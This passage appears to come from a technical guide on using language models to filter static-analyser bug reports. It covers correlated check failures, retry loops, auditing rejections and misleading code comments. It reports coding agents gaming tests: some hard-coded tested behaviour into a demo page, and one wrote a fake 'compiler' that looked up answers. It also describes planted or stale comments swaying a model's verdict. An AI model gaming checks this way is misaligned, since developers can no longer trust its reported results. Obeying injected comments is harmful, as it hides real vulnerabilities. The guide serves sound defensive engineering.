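gpt-oss-20b has a much higher F1 score than DeepSeek R1, but it discarded more than a fifth of the real bugs, while DeepSeek R1 discarded none. GPT-5's result is excellent, but with only 23 real bugs in the sample, its true loss rate could still be about 12%. Most of the alerts also come from three projects, with one accounting for 11 of the 23 real bugs and two others for 29 of the 35 false alarms.

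Iranmanesh and colleagues recommend running an aggressive filter first, then a more careful one. This protects real bugs only if the careful model re-examines the alerts that the aggressive one dismissed, because it can't restore alerts it isn't given. With gpt-oss-20b as the first filter, GPT-5 would re-examine 38 alerts instead of all 58 and, judging by its results in the table, would restore all five real bugs.

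### Why catch rates can't be multiplied

Suppose one check catches 60% of false reports and another catches 50%, each measured alone. Multiplying the shares they miss suggests that 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of false reports get through both. That is correct only if the checks fail independently. If the weaker check catches nothing that the stronger one misses, 40% get through. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

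The developer therefore has to measure B on the reports that A lets through. In the illustrative example, the agreement test removes 170 (40%) of the 425 false reports that reach it. If it ran first, it might remove a larger or smaller share of the original 800.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a false alarm shared by two analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep. A Java program stores a user's text in a lookup table under one key and a harmless fixed text under another. It then reads the harmless text and uses it in a system command. Both analysers wrongly report that a user could run commands, because neither tracks which key holds which text. Across the whole benchmark, the four analysers in the study shared many false alarms, which requiring two of them to agree would not remove. Agents that could examine the code themselves did much better. The analysers together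 had flagged over 92% of the harmless programs, and the best agent reduced this to 6.3%.

Checks can also fail together because they lack the same information, just as repeated answers from one model share mistakes. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of security alerts from computer networks, all five existing approaches missed the same 26 of 225 attacks. The study's system, AIDA, passed 23 of them to a person. In the study's tests, AIDA always retrieved some records before deciding on an attack alert.

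An earlier check can cause a later one to fail. *Trusting the Tool* gave models functions from real projects together with an analyser's notes, some of them deliberately false. False notes that the code contained a safety check significantly lowered detection of real vulnerabilities in five of eleven model set-ups, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. If one stage of a pipeline wrongly records that a value is safe and the next stage's prompt repeats this as fact, the next stage is likely to make the same mistake.

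Verifying each note in a separate call and showing the model which notes the code contradicted raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's chat model on functions with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by half as much, which could be due to chance. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help.

Catch rates also depend on the model and the task. In a preliminary experiment for the same study, all 337 checkable claims that DeepSeek's chat model made about the structure of short Python programs were true. A parser-based check therefore had no errors to catch, though it may still be useful on larger programs.

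### Repeating until a check passes

When an answer fails a check, a pipeline can reject it or, as *E&V* did, return the error message to the model and try again until the check passes. Retrying selects for answers that satisfy the check, whether or not they are correct.

Later attempts can even make the results worse, because the tasks still unsolved are the hard ones. Suppose a model writes programs for 500 easy and 500 hard tasks. On an easy task, each attempt has a 0.80 probability of being correct and a 0.02 probability of being wrong but passing the check. On a hard task, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.15. All other attempts fail the check, and the model tries again.

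| Attempt | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 425 | 85 | 83% |
| 2 | 92 | 62 | 60% |
| 3 | 29 | 48 | 37% |
| 4 | 15 | 38 | 28% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the pipeline should stop after two attempts. In experiments with models such as Llama 3.1, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*) found that the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computing cost nothing. When the model is weak and mistakes do a lot of harm, the best number could be zero.

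These were independent attempts. When a model gets feedback from a check, it can also work towards passing that check instead of doing the task. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two coding agents rebuild a table component as a reusable library. The tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs without access to the 222 tests, the agents produced real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189. In twelve further runs the agents could run the tests, and in the eleven where they did so, they passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those eleven, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. One run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines.

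*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 30 larger tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. More rounds of improvement did not reliably close the gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

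A pipeline should therefore limit the number of retries and keep at least one check outside the retry loop. This check runs once, at the end, and the pipeline never passes its result to the model. An answer that fails this check should go to a person, because another retry would make the check part of the loop.

### Auditing what a filter rejects

Reviewers see the reports that a pipeline keeps, so they will notice its false alarms, but they won't notice the real bugs it discards unless someone looks for them. Looking for them requires a record of every rejection. *Mjolnir* (2026), which searches for vulnerabilities in firmware, keeps one record per finding, and each stage adds its result to that record, so a developer can see which stage closed the finding.

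With such records, the developer can draw a random sample from each check's rejections and have people judge the reports without seeing the pipeline's verdict. If a check rejected N reports and x of the n sampled ones turn out to be real, it has lost about

N × x / n

real bugs. In the illustrative example, suppose that people examine 50 of the 190 reports rejected by the agreement test and find five real bugs. The estimate is 19 lost bugs, close to the actual 20, but with a sample of this size the true number could be anywhere from about 8 to 40. If 50 of the 230 reports rejected by the order check contain no real bug, there could still be as many as 11 among the 230.

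Sampling each check's rejected reports separately is more informative than drawing one sample from all 719. A combined sample of 100 would contain only about three real bugs, too few to show which check is wrongly rejecting them.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) includes a small audit of this kind. The study used models and test runs to find programming tasks with faulty tests, then examined a random sample of 79 tasks that had been cleared. Two of them (2.5%) were faulty, though the true rate among cleared tasks could be between 0.3% and 9%.

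An audit can also reveal faults in the checks. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the programs that checked coding agents' work. Of these, 24 made the programs reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

The developer should repeat the audit after changing the model or the prompt. In *ZeroFalse*, replacing a simpler prompt with a detailed one raised GPT-5's F1 score on OpenVuln from 0.621 to 0.955 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.615 to 0.372.

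### Text in the code that misleads the model

Source code contains comments, names and other text written by people, and a model reads them along with its instructions. A comment that a length has already been checked may stop the model from checking it, whether the comment is out of date or was planted by an attacker. *Trusting the Tool* cites several studies in which comments or descriptions of code changes altered models' verdicts, and one in which hostile comments had no significant effect on leading models.

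The prompt in *ZeroFalse* tells the model not to treat anything inside the code as an instruction. A study cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that separating the code from comments nobody can verify protects better than telling the model to distrust them. A parser can remove comments before the code reaches the model, but this also removes any useful explanations and leaves misleading names and text strings in place.

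Misleading text in comments or strings does not directly affect name lookups, parser-based order tests, provers or memory checkers such as AddressSanitizer, because they skip comments and treat strings as data. Agreement and contradiction tests offer little protection, since the model receives the same comment every time. A proof can be affected indirectly if the model relies on a comment about length and builds the supposed limit into its harness. Evident's check on input ranges guards against this.
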